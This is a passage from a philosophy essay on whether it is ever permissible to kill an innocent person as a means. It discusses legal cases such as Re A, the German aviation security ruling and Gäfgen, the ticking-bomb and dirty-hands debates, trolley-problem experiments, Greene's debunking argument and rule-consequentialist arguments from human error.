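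The trial judge had allowed the operation by comparing it to withdrawing treatment. The Court of Appeal rejected the comparison because surgery is an act, but all three judges still allowed the operation. The Australian judge Michael Kirby later said that their reasons "could not have been more different". Lord Justice Ward argued that the doctors had irreconcilable duties to the two children and so had to be free to choose the lesser evil. He also compared the operation to self-defence. He argued that it would be lawful to kill a six-year-old boy to stop him shooting other children in a playground, even though he was too young to commit a crime, and that Mary was likewise killing Jodie.

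Lord Justice Brooke relied on necessity. Under the definition he used, a necessary act must avoid an inevitable and irreparable evil, go no further than is reasonably necessary, and do no disproportionate harm. He thought Coleridge's objections did not apply because Mary was "self-designated for a very early death", so nobody had to choose a victim. Lord Justice Robert Walker stressed that the surgeons' purpose was to save Jodie, not to kill Mary. The surgeons operated that November, and Jodie survived.

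The principle about means does not forbid the operation to separate Jodie from Mary. Jodie needed the separation, and she would have been just as safe if Mary had somehow lived. Parker's killers, by contrast, needed his body for food.

In 2005 the German parliament passed a law allowing the defence minister to order the air force to shoot down a hijacked plane if the hijackers meant to use it to kill people and nothing else could stop them. Six frequent air travellers challenged the law, and the Federal Constitutional Court declared it void in its *Judgment of 15 February 2006*. The court held that shooting down innocent passengers would violate their right to life and their human dignity. It reasoned that the state would be treating them as mere objects, because they would be "killed as a means to save others".

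This description is doubtful by the tests philosophers use. The missile would work just as well if the hijackers were alone on the plane, so the passengers are more like people who live next to a munitions factory than like the patient in Transplant. The court seems to have meant something broader, that a state may not decide that innocent people will die so that others can live. This forbids much more than the principle about means. The court was considering only action outside war; in war, tactical bombers do kill people in this way.

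The government also has a duty to protect the people on the ground, but the court held that it may do so only by constitutional means, so the duty not to kill limits how the state may rescue people. The court did not object to shooting down a plane that carried only the attackers, since they could save themselves by turning back. It did not decide whether a minister who gave the forbidden order would be guilty of a crime. In 2012 the court relaxed its limits on using military weapons inside Germany, but it did not lift the ban on shooting down planes with innocent passengers aboard.

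### Victims who will die anyway

Some defenders of the German law argued that the passengers would die anyway. The Federal Constitutional Court replied that officials could rarely be sure of this. The passengers might still overpower the hijackers, and pilots told the court that people on the ground would often have to guess what was happening on board. The court also held that people keep their dignity and the same right to life however little time they have left.

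It is hard to deny that dying people keep their right to life. Someone who poisons a man with a week to live is a murderer, and a surgeon may not cut out the heart of an unwilling patient who will die tonight. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a view on which constraints forbid causing a death but not hastening one that is about to happen. On this view, if a climber is about to fall to his death and will drag his rescuer down with him, the rescuer may cut the rope. Since every killing makes a death come sooner, a defender of the view has to say how close the death must be, and why the surgeon may not hasten the death of a patient who has an hour left.

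Bernard Williams's best-known example, from "A Critique of Utilitarianism" (1973), leaves no doubt about the facts. Jim is on a botanical expedition when he comes to a South American town where soldiers are about to shoot twenty captives. The captain offers him, as an honoured visitor, the privilege of shooting one of them. If Jim accepts, the other nineteen will go free; otherwise the soldiers will shoot all twenty. The captives beg him to accept. Williams was inclined to think that Jim should do it, but he objected that utilitarians would find the answer obvious and give no special importance to the fact that Jim himself would be the killer.

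If the principle is absolute, Jim must refuse, because the captive is innocent and killing him is the means of saving the rest. A threshold deontologist could say that taking a few minutes of someone's life requires less justification than taking forty years, so saving nineteen lives might justify the killing here even if it would not in Transplant.

| Victim | Likely to die soon anyway? | Does killing the victim help to save the others? | Could the victim have gained from the plan beforehand? | Verdict |
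|---|---|---|---|---|
| Richard Parker | Yes | Yes, as food | Only if the four had drawn lots | Murder |
| Mary | Yes | No | No | Lawful |
| The airline passengers | Yes, unless the hijacking fails | No | No | Parliament may not authorise it |
| Jim's captive | Yes | Yes, because it satisfies the captain | Yes, if Jim chooses at random | Williams: probably right |

All four victims were likely to die soon, but the verdicts differ, so something else must matter too. In Jim's case, consent seems to matter at least as much. If he chooses at random, each captive's chance of living rises from zero to 95%, which is why they all want him to accept. The passengers gain nothing from the missile. Parker would have had a similar reason to agree to a lottery, but the men did not hold one, and it would not have helped them in court. Coleridge thought it "somewhat strange" that an American court had recommended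 a ballot to decide whom to throw out of a lifeboat.

We can separate the two factors by supposing that the captain names the captive Jim must shoot, and that this man begs Jim not to. He will die within minutes whatever Jim does, and if Jim respects his wishes, nineteen other people will die too. This case is harder than the original, but many people would probably still say that Jim may shoot, so the fact that the man will die anyway seems to weaken the constraint.

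### Torture and the ticking bomb

The law allows killing in war and in self-defence, but the ban on torture has no such exceptions. Under Article 2 of the United Nations' 1984 *Convention against Torture*, no "exceptional circumstances whatsoever", including war, the threat of war, internal political instability or any other public emergency, "may be invoked ...".

The standard objection is the ticking bomb case, in which the police have caught a terrorist who knows where a bomb is, and many people will die unless they force him to talk. The police in Frankfurt thought they faced a similar choice in 2002. Magnus Gäfgen, a law student, had kidnapped an eleven-year-old boy and demanded a million euros from the boy's parents. The police arrested him after he collected the ransom, but he would not say where the boy was. The deputy police chief, Wolfgang Daschner, ignored the objections of his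 department heads and ordered an officer to threaten Gäfgen with severe pain. If the threat failed, a specially trained officer was to inflict the pain under medical supervision. After about ten minutes Gäfgen revealed where he had hidden the body of the boy, whom he had killed before demanding the ransom.

A German court convicted Daschner and the other officer, holding that human dignity cannot be balanced against other interests. But it accepted that they had only wanted to save the child, and gave them fines of €10,800 and €3,600, payable only if they offended again. The European Court of Human Rights, in *Case of Gäfgen v. Germany* (2010), held that the threat was inhuman treatment, though not cruel enough to be torture, and that the European Convention on Human Rights forbids both even when someone's life is at risk. REDRESS, a human rights organisation that took part in the case, reports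 in *Gäfgen v Germany (third party intervention)* that the European Court also criticised the fines as disproportionate. Gäfgen remained in prison for murder, and a German court later awarded him €3,000 in compensation for the threat.

The principle against harming innocent people does not protect Gäfgen, because he was guilty, so the ban on torture needs another basis. It is not obvious that dignity provides one. The Federal Constitutional Court thought that shooting down hijackers respects their dignity because they can avoid it by giving up their plan. Gäfgen could also have avoided the pain, by answering the question. One difference is that the hijackers are still attacking people, whereas Gäfgen was handcuffed in a police station. The American philosopher Henry Shue argued in 1978 that torture is especially bad because it attacks someone who is already defenceless. But if the boy had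 been alive and slowly dying in a hut, it would be less clear that Gäfgen's attack on him was over.

In *Public Committee Against Torture v. Israel* (1999), the Supreme Court of Israel considered the General Security Service's system of interrogation. Investigators shook suspects violently, and tied them to low, tilted chairs with sacks over their heads while loud music played. One man had died after investigators shook him. The state pointed out that terrorists had killed 121 people in less than two and a half years. It argued that Israel's defence of necessity, which protects people who commit an offence to save a life, authorised investigators to use these methods on a suspect who knew about a ticking bomb.

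The court disagreed. It described necessity as a defence for someone who improvises in an unforeseen emergency, which cannot be a basis for standing instructions, so investigators had no authority to use these methods. Aharon Barak, the court's president, wrote that "a democracy must sometimes fight with one hand tied behind its back." But an investigator who used force to find a ticking bomb might still plead necessity at trial, and the court was willing to assume that the defence could apply even if the bomb would not go off for weeks. It also left parliament free to consider a law permitting physical pressure, within constitutional limits.

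### Dirty hands

Some people think that Daschner did the right thing and that the court was also right to convict him. One explanation is that an official can be right to do something that is still wrong.

The German sociologist Max Weber laid the groundwork for this view in his 1919 lecture *Politics as a Vocation*. He contrasted an ethic of conviction, on which people do what is right and leave the results to God, with an ethic of responsibility, on which they must answer for the results they could foresee. Weber thought that politicians use violence and cannot live by conviction alone, though he admired a responsible politician who eventually refuses to go further.

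In "Political Action: The Problem of Dirty Hands" (1973), Michael Walzer imagines a newly elected leader who learns that a captured rebel knows where bombs are hidden in apartment buildings across the city, set to go off within a day. The leader orders his men to torture the rebel, although he believes that torture is always wrong. Walzer thinks that the leader should give the order, and that he commits a moral crime by doing so. On this view, unlike in threshold deontology, torture remains wrong even when the stakes are high enough to require it. Walzer says we can recognise a moral politician by his dirty hands, because someone who cared only about morality would have refused to give the order, and someone who cared only about politics would pretend that his hands were clean.

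Walzer was dissatisfied with Weber's picture of a leader who suffers privately for what he has done, because the leader then decides for himself how much to suffer. He preferred the assassins in a play by Albert Camus, who kill a Russian grand duke for a cause they believe in and accept that they should be executed for the killing. He admitted that we seldom have a similar way to punish politicians.

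Critics think this is incoherent, because if the leader ought to order the torture, ordering it can't be wrong. The philosopher Kai Nielsen argued that a politician who chooses the lesser evil has done what he should and is not guilty of anything. He may still feel guilty, like the careful driver whose car kills a boy on a sled.

Walzer's defenders have two main replies. They can accept that the leader faces a true moral dilemma and give up one of the principles used to derive a contradiction from such dilemmas. Or they can say that "right" and "wrong" have different senses here, so that the order to torture is right given everything at stake but still wrongs the prisoner. Michael Stocker similarly held that an act can be justified as a whole and still contain a wrong that the justification does not cancel.

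Stocker's reply removes the contradiction, but it makes dirty hands less unusual than Walzer suggested. Someone who breaks a promise to save a life also does the right thing and may still owe an apology. The leader's case differs because the wrong is more serious and because he did it on behalf of other people, who may prefer not to know about it.

The criminal law has no obvious category for Walzer's leader. In a case that the Court of Appeal discussed, the Canadian judge Bertha Wilson explained that a justified act is rightful, whereas someone who pleads an excuse asks for compassion for having done wrong under pressure. The leader cannot call his act simply rightful, and he does not ask for compassion, since he would give the same order again.

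### Supreme emergency

Walzer applied a similar idea to war in *Just and Unjust Wars* (1977). He thought a state may deliberately kill innocent people only in a "supreme emergency", a phrase he took from Winston Churchill. The danger must be close and extraordinary, such as conquest by the Nazis, and there must be no other way to resist it. Walzer thought Britain may have been in this position between 1940 and early 1942, when it could attack Germany almost only with bombers too inaccurate to hit anything smaller than a city. Most of the bombing's victims died after the emergency had passed. The bombing of Hiroshima did not qualify either, because Japan did not threaten anyone with a comparable disaster in 1945.

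In his later essay "Emergency Ethics", Walzer explained that the exception exists to protect political communities. He argued that people may not kill an innocent person to save themselves, as *Dudley and Stephens* also held, but that leaders may have to do so when their whole community's survival is at stake. The Federal Constitutional Court similarly left open whether citizens might have a duty to sacrifice themselves when an attack threatens to destroy the state, because hijackings do not usually pose that threat.

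The restriction is difficult to defend. An epidemic that would kill a million people scattered around the world might not threaten any political community, yet it is hard to see why preventing it should justify less than saving a community would. The Australian philosopher Tony Coady objected that the exception favours states. If a state may kill innocent people when its community faces destruction, a stateless people in the same danger can make the same argument for terrorism. Walzer could accept this, but leaders of every kind tend to believe their own crisis is a supreme emergency.

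### Whether the law should make exceptions

Someone can believe that torture would be right in a true ticking-bomb case and still want the law to forbid it without exception. In such a case the police must have the right person, who must know where the bomb is and tell the truth in time, and there must be no other way to find it. Officials can believe all this and be wrong. Daschner hoped to save a boy who was already dead. Torture also has to be organised in advance to work when it is needed. Daschner already had a police doctor willing to supervise, and someone has to train the specialists. Shue thought that such a practice would inevitably spread beyond the cases that justified it. Some petitioners before the Supreme Court of Israel argued similarly that because most uses of physical force in interrogation were illegal, the courts should ban them all, even if a few were justified.

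The American lawyer Alan Dershowitz argued that if officials are going to torture people in emergencies anyway, they should first have to persuade a judge to issue a warrant, so that someone is accountable. His critics replied that warrants would make torture routine, and that judges would seldom refuse one when the police said a bomb was about to go off.

A necessity defence at trial avoids some of these problems. Officials have no permission beforehand and must consider that they may go to prison if they are mistaken. The defence also partly answers Coleridge's question about who judges the necessity, because a court would decide rather than the person who benefited. The best argument for it is that it seems unjust to convict people for doing what they ought to have done. A law that everyone hopes officials will break in an emergency also leaves them dependent on the mercy of prosecutors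 and governments.

But if officials know that the defence will succeed, it works much like permission. In two later cases, *Abu Ghosh* (2017) and *Tbeish* (2018), Israel's Supreme Court refused to order criminal investigations of interrogators after the authorities had decided not to prosecute them. Critics of the 1999 ruling see these refusals as evidence that a defence meant for improvised responses to emergencies had become part of the interrogation system.

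A state can also convict people but punish them lightly, as happened with Dudley and Stephens and with Daschner. This comes close to what Walzer wanted, since it publicly condemns the act while recognising why the person did it. But Daschner never had to pay his fine, and he later became chief of another police department. A penalty severe enough to deter officials who are mistaken about the emergency would also punish the rare official who is right.

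## What experiments on moral judgement show

The main support for the principle is that it fits what people think about cases such as Transplant, Trolley and Footbridge. Philosophers long relied on their own reactions and those of their students. Since about 2000, psychologists have put the same cases to many thousands of people to find out how common these reactions are and which features of the cases produce them.

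This research mostly bears on the comparative version of the principle, which is that harm is harder to justify as a means than as a side effect. It provides little evidence about whether any constraint is absolute.

Experiments on moral judgement show only how people judge. Someone who concludes that pushing the large man is wrong because most people think so must also assume that people are usually right about such questions. Arguing that people are mistaken because of what influences them likewise requires the premise that the influence is a bad one.

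### How people judge the standard cases

The largest survey used a website called Moral Machine, which researchers had built to study the ethics of self-driving cars. Visitors could also look at pictures of Trolley, Loop and Footbridge and choose what "the man in blue" should do. *Universals and variations in moral decisions made in 42 countries* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2020) analysed the answers of 70,000 people. On average across countries, 81% chose to sacrifice the one person in Trolley, 72% in Loop and 51% in Footbridge, and the three dilemmas came in the same order in every country.

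The order of support fits the principle, but the size of the gaps doesn't. In Loop the trolley stops only because it hits the worker, so if people cared only about means and side effects, they would judge Loop as harshly as Footbridge. But support falls by 9 points between Trolley and Loop and by another 21 between Loop and Footbridge. Perhaps some people don't see the death in Loop as a means, but the larger gap suggests that something else about pushing bothers people.

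Answers to Loop also vary widely between studies. *To beckon or not to beckon* (McHugh, Francis and colleagues, 2024) cites an earlier survey of 2,612 people in which 56% would turn the trolley, and a class of 41 ethics students in which 90% would. A test of a theory against popular judgement about Loop should therefore specify whose judgements it uses.

The figure for Footbridge is even more awkward, because philosophers often say that most people condemn the push. The website's visitors were not typical, since Awad and colleagues estimate that a third were young, college-educated men. But they also cite evidence that acceptance of such sacrifices has risen for decades, reaching 45 to 60% among people born after 1990. Professional philosophers are more reluctant to accept them. In surveys by David Bourget and David Chalmers, 68% would turn the trolley but only 22% would push the man. Their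 answers are not independent evidence for their theories. As the Brains Blog's *Cognitive Science of Philosophy Symposium* reports, philosophers who call themselves consequentialists endorse sacrifices more often than deontologists do, and it is hard to know whether the theory or the reaction came first.

Awad and colleagues found that people accept a sacrifice more often in countries where it is easy to make new friends and leave old ones. Across 23 countries, the correlation was 0.67 for Trolley and 0.64 for Footbridge. They suggest that people who endorse sacrifices seem less trustworthy, and that this is a bigger problem where friends are hard to replace. If so, some respondents may reject a sacrifice partly because accepting it would make them look untrustworthy. But the correlation is about equally strong in both cases, so it doesn't explain why people judge them differently.

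Awad and colleagues think the shared order probably comes from basic cognitive processes rather than local norms. *Cross-cultural differences in resolving sacrificial dilemmas* (2025) objects that they offer no evidence for this. Even if Awad and colleagues are right, it doesn't follow that the order is morally correct, since people everywhere might share the same mistake.

### Using a person or using force

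Footbridge differs from Trolley in two ways that are easy to confuse. In Footbridge, the large man's death is a means of saving the five, and the agent uses muscular effort to kill him, which psychologists call personal force.

In 2009 the psychologist Joshua Greene and his colleagues tested how touch and force affect people's judgements by changing how the man falls in the footbridge case. Touch made little difference, as about 31% of respondents approved of pushing him by hand and 33% of pushing him with a pole. About 60% approved of dropping him through a trapdoor by pulling a switch. Force alone did not bother people much either, since 81% approved when the agent had to run along a narrow footbridge to reach a switch and knocked someone off on the way. People objected most when the agent used force on someone whose death was a means of saving the others.

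Bago, Kovacs and colleagues (2022), in *Situational factors shape moral judgements in the trolley dilemma*, repeated the experiments with 27,502 people in 45 countries, who rated each act from 1 (completely unacceptable) to 9 (completely acceptable). The table gives their main results for the trolley cases. The last column shows how much more the use of force lowered the rating when the death was a means than when it was a side effect.

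| Group of countries | Drop in rating due to personal force | Extra drop when the death is also a means |
|---|---|---|
| Western | 0.59 | 1.23 |
| Southern | 1.10 | 1.00 (just short of strong evidence) |
| Eastern | 0.85 | None found (inconclusive) |

These results leave out 81% of the participants, mostly because they already knew about trolley problems. When Bago and colleagues included everyone, they found strong evidence for the combined effect in all three groups. But in a second set of cases, about people drowning near a speedboat, the evidence was strong only in Western countries. In *Effects of personal force and physical contact on moral decision-making*, a study of 268 people, Lynds and Mackinnon (2024) also found that force lowered ratings, but they replicated only part of the 2009 results.

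The most important comparison for the principle is between using a switch to turn the trolley and using a switch to drop the man. Neither act involves personal force, but only the second uses someone as a means. Bago and colleagues found strong evidence in every group of countries that people judge the two acts differently.

McHugh and colleagues provide further evidence from cases in which the agent only makes a gesture. In one, you wave at five workers to get them off the track, but another man also sees you, steps onto the track and dies. In another, you beckon to a large man, who walks in front of the trolley and dies stopping it. The philosopher Peter Railton had found that his students accepted waving but not beckoning, and suggested that beckoning someone to his death betrays his trust. McHugh and colleagues added a version in which waving kills someone as a means and one in which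 beckoning kills someone as a side effect. The gesture made no difference to the judgements of 305 students at the University of Limerick. On a scale from 1 (wrong) to 7 (right), they gave an average rating of 3.2 when the death was a means and 5.0 when it was a side effect.

This difference is large, but it is probably smaller than the study suggests. Every student read all four versions, so the contrast was hard to miss. Of the original 306 students, 86 failed an attention check, but McHugh and colleagues excluded only the one who failed both checks. They report that in a 2017 meta-analysis of many earlier studies, whether the harm was a means or a side effect made only a small difference to people's judgements, and that this difference depended partly on personal force.

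Another of Railton's cases points the other way. A suicide bomber is running towards the closing doors of a crowded bus as you and a large man get off. If you push the man hard into the bomber, both of them will die on the pavement. If you don't, the bomber will kill five passengers, and the large man will be safe. Pushing him means using an innocent man's body by force, yet most of Railton's students approved, and 49% said they would trust a roommate more for having done it. Railton's classes were small, with at most 45 students answering, and the case may remind people of heroism in a terrorist attack. Still, the result is evidence that the principle does not fit every common judgement.

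### Reasons people cannot give

People can state some of the principles their moral judgements seem to follow more readily than others. In 2006, Fiery Cushman, Liane Young and Marc Hauser gave people pairs of cases that differed in only one respect and asked them to justify any difference in their answers. Most people who judged an action differently from an omission could give that distinction as their reason. More than half could do the same for physical contact, though some then said that contact shouldn't matter. Only about a third could do it for the distinction between harm used as a means and harm as a side effect.

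This doesn't count against the principle by itself, since people can speak grammatically without being able to state the rules of grammar. But it makes it harder to claim that ordinary people *accept* the principle. They tend to judge as though it were true, and the principle could explain that tendency, but other explanations may fit as well. *Beyond Trolleyology*, a 2024 review, presents a model that separates people's concern for results from their respect for moral norms and from a general preference for doing nothing, so someone who declines to push the man may simply prefer not to act.

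The judgements also depend on the order in which people read the cases. In 2012, Eric Schwitzgebel and Cushman gave similar cases in varying orders to professional philosophers, other academics and members of the public. People who had just read about pushing a man were more likely to condemn turning the trolley as well. The order affected philosophers as much as everyone else, and it even affected whether they later endorsed the doctrine of double effect. In a second study, in 2015, Schwitzgebel and Cushman made some participants wait and encouraged them to think about different versions of the case. Neither this nor expertise on the issue reduced the effect.

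An argument that relies on the contrast between Trolley and Footbridge should not depend on which case the reader sees first. But the order mostly affects judgements about Trolley, while the judgement that pushing is wrong is more stable. The order effect therefore casts more doubt on the claim that killing as a side effect is permissible than on the claim that killing as a means is wrong. The principle can explain the difference between the cases only if both claims are true.

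### Choices that seem real

In nearly all this research, participants say what they would do or approve of in an imaginary case. In 2018, Dries Bostyn, Sybren Sevenhant and Arne Roets tested something closer to a real choice. They showed people two cages, one holding five mice and the other one mouse, and said that the five would soon receive a painful but harmless electric shock. Pressing a button would send the shock to the single mouse instead. No mouse received a shock, but the participants did not know that.

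"Of Mice, Men, and Trolleys" (2018) reports an experiment in which participants were told that five mice would get a painful electric shock unless they pressed a button to shock one other mouse instead. No mouse was actually shocked. About 84% pressed the button. Of a separate group who only imagined the situation, 66% said they would. People's answers to the usual hypothetical dilemmas did not predict whether they pressed it.

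This is a good reason not to treat survey answers as forecasts of behaviour. It is much weaker evidence about the principle, because the experiment resembles Trolley, not Footbridge. The single mouse's pain did not help the five, so nobody had to harm one animal as a means. Many people also think it is permissible to use animals in ways that would be wrong with people. And what people do under pressure is not always a better guide to what is right than what they think when calm.

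### Greene's debunking argument

Greene has used findings like these to argue that people should stop trusting their reaction to Footbridge. His work began with *An fMRI Investigation of Emotional Engagement in Moral Judgment* (Greene and colleagues, 2001). In each of two experiments, nine people judged 60 dilemmas while their brains were scanned. Some dilemmas were "personal", such as pushing the large man or stealing someone's organs to save five people. Others were "impersonal", such as turning the trolley or keeping the money from a lost wallet. Brain areas that earlier studies had linked to emotion were more active during the personal dilemmas. People who approved of a personal violation also took longer to answer, as if they had to overcome an emotional response.

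In a follow-up study, *The neural bases of cognitive conflict and control in moral judgment* (2004), Greene, Nystrom and colleagues linked difficult personal dilemmas to greater activity in brain areas involved in abstract reasoning and self-control. Greene concluded that emotion and reasoning compete, with emotion usually favouring the constraint and reasoning the better result.

The early evidence was weaker than it looked, partly because the personal and impersonal dilemmas differed in many ways. Comparing them could not show whether people were responding to the difference between harm as a means and harm as a side effect. In 2009 McGuire and colleagues reanalysed the response times and found that the delay came largely from a few dilemmas in which almost everyone had quickly rejected the proposed action. Greene accepted this criticism but thought later experiments supported his theory.

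In 2001 Greene and colleagues said that their conclusion was "descriptive rather than prescriptive". Greene went further in his 2008 essay "The Secret Joke of Kant's Soul" and in later work. Applied to Footbridge, his argument is roughly this:

1. People judge that pushing the man is wrong because of an automatic emotional response.
2. That response depends on whether the agent uses personal force.
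3. Whether the agent uses personal force makes no moral difference.
4. So the response is not a good reason to think that pushing the man is worse than turning the trolley.

He suspects that much deontological theory is an attempt to rationalise such responses after the fact, and concludes that we should rely more on consequentialist reasoning.

Selim Berker replied in "The Normative Insignificance of Neuroscience" (2009) that this argument does not need the brain scans. Its third step is a moral judgement, which a scan cannot establish. If we accept that judgement, and a survey shows that people respond to force, the conclusion follows whatever part of the brain is responsible. Berker added that Greene must rely on intuition to decide which features matter, so he cannot dismiss intuition in general.

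Greene accepts that he needs a moral premise, but thinks it can be one that nobody disputes. If researchers found that juries convict defendants partly because of their race, we would distrust those verdicts, even though the premise that race is irrelevant is a moral one. This is a fair reply. Hardly anyone thinks that killing a man with a pole is much worse than killing him with a switch, and it is useful to learn that many people judge as if it were.

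The second step is the weakest. Frances Kamm, who also criticised Greene, has a case in which five people sit on a giant turntable in the path of a trolley. You can push the turntable round to save them, but the turntable will hit and kill a bystander. Kamm thinks this is permissible, even though you use your own strength. She also thinks it is wrong to drop the large man through a trapdoor from a distance. So her view does not depend on force, and the surveys show that other people's judgements don't depend on it entirely either. Bago and colleagues and McHugh and colleagues found that people respond to the difference between means and side effects even when nobody uses force.

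Greene needs a different argument to debunk that response as well. In *Moral Tribes* (2013), he suggests that an automatic alarm in the brain checks our plans for violence, but can follow only the chain of events that leads to our goal. It would therefore detect harm that is a step towards the goal and miss harm that is a side effect. If he is right, people object less to harmful side effects because the alarm misses them, not because people have recognised a moral difference.

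Greene's hypothesis may be true, but it does not show that there is no moral difference. An alarm that responds only to harm as a means could still be responding to something important. The hypothesis does weaken the argument from people's judgements, because it explains why they would judge this way even if the principle were false. A defender of the principle would then need an independent reason to think means matter, such as Quinn's claim about treating people as available for one's purposes. Whether or not Greene is right, the findings about force weaken the argument somewhat, because nobody can now cite the whole gap between Trolley and Footbridge as evidence for the principle.

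### The dispute over the trolley method

Some philosophers think it was a mistake to rely on such cases at all. Crain makes three complaints in *Three Shortcomings of the Trolley Method of Moral Philosophy* (*Journal of Ethics and Social Philosophy*, 2023). First, trolley problems draw attention to rare emergencies and away from ordinary moral life, such as how often to visit one's parents or whether to gossip. Second, readers unknowingly fill in details about the people in these cases, even though the cases seem to be about anybody. When Crain asks students whether an unarmed bystander must stop a violent attack, most say yes, and most have imagined an able-bodied man. They change their answer if the bystander is a grandfather with a cane. Third, the cases portray moral decisions as fully conscious choices among fixed options, like voting in a booth, whereas most of what people do comes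 from habit and circumstance.

*In Defense of the Trolley Method* (Stoner and Swartwood 2025) replies in the same journal that philosophers use these examples to test particular beliefs, not to model real decisions. Transplant tests the belief that it is permissible to kill one person whenever this saves five, and anyone who thinks the surgeon acts wrongly has a reason to give up that belief. Such tests can be useful without resembling real decisions, just as a doctor needs the results of a cancer drug trial even though the trial does not resemble a conversation with a patient. To show that the surgeon's biography is irrelevant, Stoner and Swartwood invent Sara, a divorced mother of two with student loans and a difficult relationship with her parents, and ask whether she may murder someone for his organs.

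They also describe how people misuse such examples. The ticking bomb case may show that hardly anyone thinks torture is wrong in every imaginable situation, but it would be "a gross abuse" to conclude from it that governments should have torture available.

This is a convincing defence of Transplant as a counterexample, and Crain's first complaint does not weaken it. A theory that gives the wrong answer about killing a patient has a serious problem, even if surgeons rarely face the choice. But a counterexample can refute a general claim without showing what should replace it. To support the principle, its defenders have to compare many cases, find a pattern in the judgements and argue that the principle explains it best. Order effects and the influence of force do most harm here, because the argument depends on small differences between cases. Stoner and Swartwood count a judgement only if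 it survives reflection, but Schwitzgebel and Cushman's philosophers had reflected on these cases for years and still showed order effects.

Crain also quotes the legal scholar Barbara Fried's related complaint that trolley cases have led philosophers to neglect the conduct that causes nearly all accidental harm, such as driving a car or fixing a roof. In those activities nobody knows beforehand whether anyone will get hurt, or who. Even if people's judgements about Footbridge were perfectly stable, we could not infer from them how much risk a driver may impose on strangers.

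## The principle as a rule for fallible agents

The surgeon in Transplant is assumed to know that killing one patient will save five and have no other effects. Real people who think they should kill someone for a good cause know much less, and often have something to gain. Some philosophers accept the principle for this reason. They think it would be right to kill an innocent person if this really had the best results. But they argue that people who believe a killing would have the best results are so often mistaken, or deceiving themselves, that they would do better never to act on that belief. On this view, the principle is a good rule to follow but not a basic moral truth.

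G. E. Moore held a similar view. He wrote that the end always will justify the means, but he stressed the danger of departing from useful rules more than most philosophers have, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule Consequentialism* (2003). *Rule Consequentialism* adds that no serious philosopher now thinks people should decide what to do by calculating the results of each act. People seldom have the information they would need, and getting it may take more effort than the decision is worth. They also make mistakes, especially when hurried. And if everyone decided this way, people might stop trusting each other, since anyone might lie or steal after convincing themselves that it was for the best.

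Self-interest makes the mistakes worse. Smart (1956), in *Extreme and Restricted Utilitarianism*, described an unhappily married man deciding whether to divorce. He will probably exaggerate his own unhappiness and underestimate the harm to his children, so he is more likely to find the best option by following conventional morality than by working out the consequences. Hare (1978), in *Moral Conflicts*, called this "cooking" one's thinking. Someone in trouble easily believes that a lie will help him a lot and harm others very little.

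### How often the killer has to be right

Suppose people sometimes conclude that killing one innocent person will save five others. When they are right, five people live and one dies, for a net gain of four lives. When they are wrong, one person dies for nothing. If *p* is the share of these conclusions that are correct, the average gain from acting on them is

4*p* − (1 − *p*) = 5*p* − 1

Refusing gains and loses nothing, so always refusing is the better policy when *p* is below 1/5, or 20%.

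That is a low figure. People who were wrong three times out of four would still save more lives than they took, so the argument from error supports the principle only if people would be wrong even more often than that. They could be, even with good judgement, because *p* also depends on how often killing is really justified. Suppose that on 10,000 occasions someone considers killing one person to save five, that the killing would work on only 100 of them, and that people judge correctly 95% of the time, whether or not it would work. They will recognise 95 of the 100 real cases and save 475 people. They will also kill someone in 495 of the other 9,900 cases and save no one. Altogether they kill 590 people to save 475. Only 16% of their decisions to kill are correct, so they would have done better to refuse every time. If the real cases were twice as common, however, they would kill 680 people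 and save 950.

A killing can also do harm that the killer overlooks, such as provoking reprisals or encouraging imitators. If this harm is as bad as *h* further deaths, and a successful killing saves *n* people, refusing to kill is better whenever *p* is below (1 + *h*)/*n*.

| People saved if the killer is right | Always refuse if *p* is below | The same, if each killing does further harm equal to two deaths |
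|---|---|---|
| 5 | 20% | 60% |
| 50 | 2% | 6% |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 0.3% |

The table shows that the argument gets weaker as the number of lives rises, so it seems to support a threshold rather than an absolute rule. The exception would be if people's claims also become less reliable as they become grander. This may well happen, because someone who says that a killing will save thousands is often predicting the course of a war or a revolution, which is much harder than predicting whether a transplant will work. If doubling the number of lives a person promises to save at least halves the chance that they are right, a bigger promise doesn't raise the expected number of lives saved by the killing. But all these figures are invented, and the case for an absolute rule depends on the real ones.

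### Making exceptions when you are sure

People could also adopt a policy of killing only when they are unusually sure. This policy does better than never killing if confidence is a good sign of being right, but people who deceive themselves are often very confident.

The American writer Eliezer Yudkowsky developed this point in two blog posts in October 2008. In *Ends Don't Justify Means (Among Humans)*, he suggests that humans have evolved to believe sincerely that they want power for everyone's good, and then to use it for themselves once they have it. He calls this running on "corrupted hardware". If he is right, a person's belief that seizing power would help others is little evidence that it would.

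Yudkowsky therefore recommends a rule against cheating to seize power for the good of the tribe, even when it *would* benefit the tribe. This wording sounds paradoxical, but he prefers it to "even when it seems to you that it would" because he thinks people would reply that in their case it doesn't just seem that way. He describes the maxim that the end doesn't justify the means as "consequentialist reasoning at one meta-level up", because the results are terrible when humans think that it does. He says he would not endorse the maxim for a society of AIs that made well-calibrated estimates.

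In *Ethical Injunctions*, Yudkowsky argues that people who know about their bias may still fail to correct for it when they redo the calculation, because the reasoning they use to correct it may be biased too. He adds that a moment of temptation is the wrong time to decide whether one has become wiser than one's rules. He also observes that people who revise their ethics this way always seem to make them more lenient, which suggests that they are not just correcting honest mistakes.

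Even so, Yudkowsky doubts that such rules can be absolute. During the Second World War, Norwegian saboteurs boarded a ferry carrying heavy water for Germany's nuclear programme. A watchman discovered them, but let them stay when they told him they were escaping the Gestapo. They thanked him but did not warn him, and eighteen people died when the ferry sank. Yudkowsky thinks Germany very probably would not have built a bomb anyway, but he "can't say a word against" what the saboteurs did.

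The case also suggests that the argument from error supports a broader rule than the principle about means: a rule against killing innocent people for a good cause, whether as a means or as a side effect. The saboteurs needed to sink the cargo, not to kill the passengers, so the deaths were a side effect. But they were as likely to be wrong about the benefits as someone who kills as a means. One could reply that people can always keep a rule against killing as a means, but not a rule against all foreseen killing. This gives a practical reason to limit the rule to killing as a means, but it does not show that people judge worse when they plan to use someone than when they plan to harm a bystander.

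### Rule worship

Smart had no objection to people following rules when they are short of time or can't trust themselves. He objected to people who follow a rule even when they *know* breaking it would be better. Suppose a rule gives the best results in 99% of cases, and you have worked out, with complete confidence in your impartiality, that this case is in the other 1%. Smart thought obeying the rule anyway would be "superstitious rule-worship".

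Smart compared such people to sailors with a nautical almanac that gives their correct position 99% of the time. A sailor who is sure of having calculated the ship's true position would be foolish to go by the almanac instead. But he allowed that a sailor who is likely to make mistakes should stick to the almanac. He and Yudkowsky therefore largely agree about people who cannot trust their calculations.

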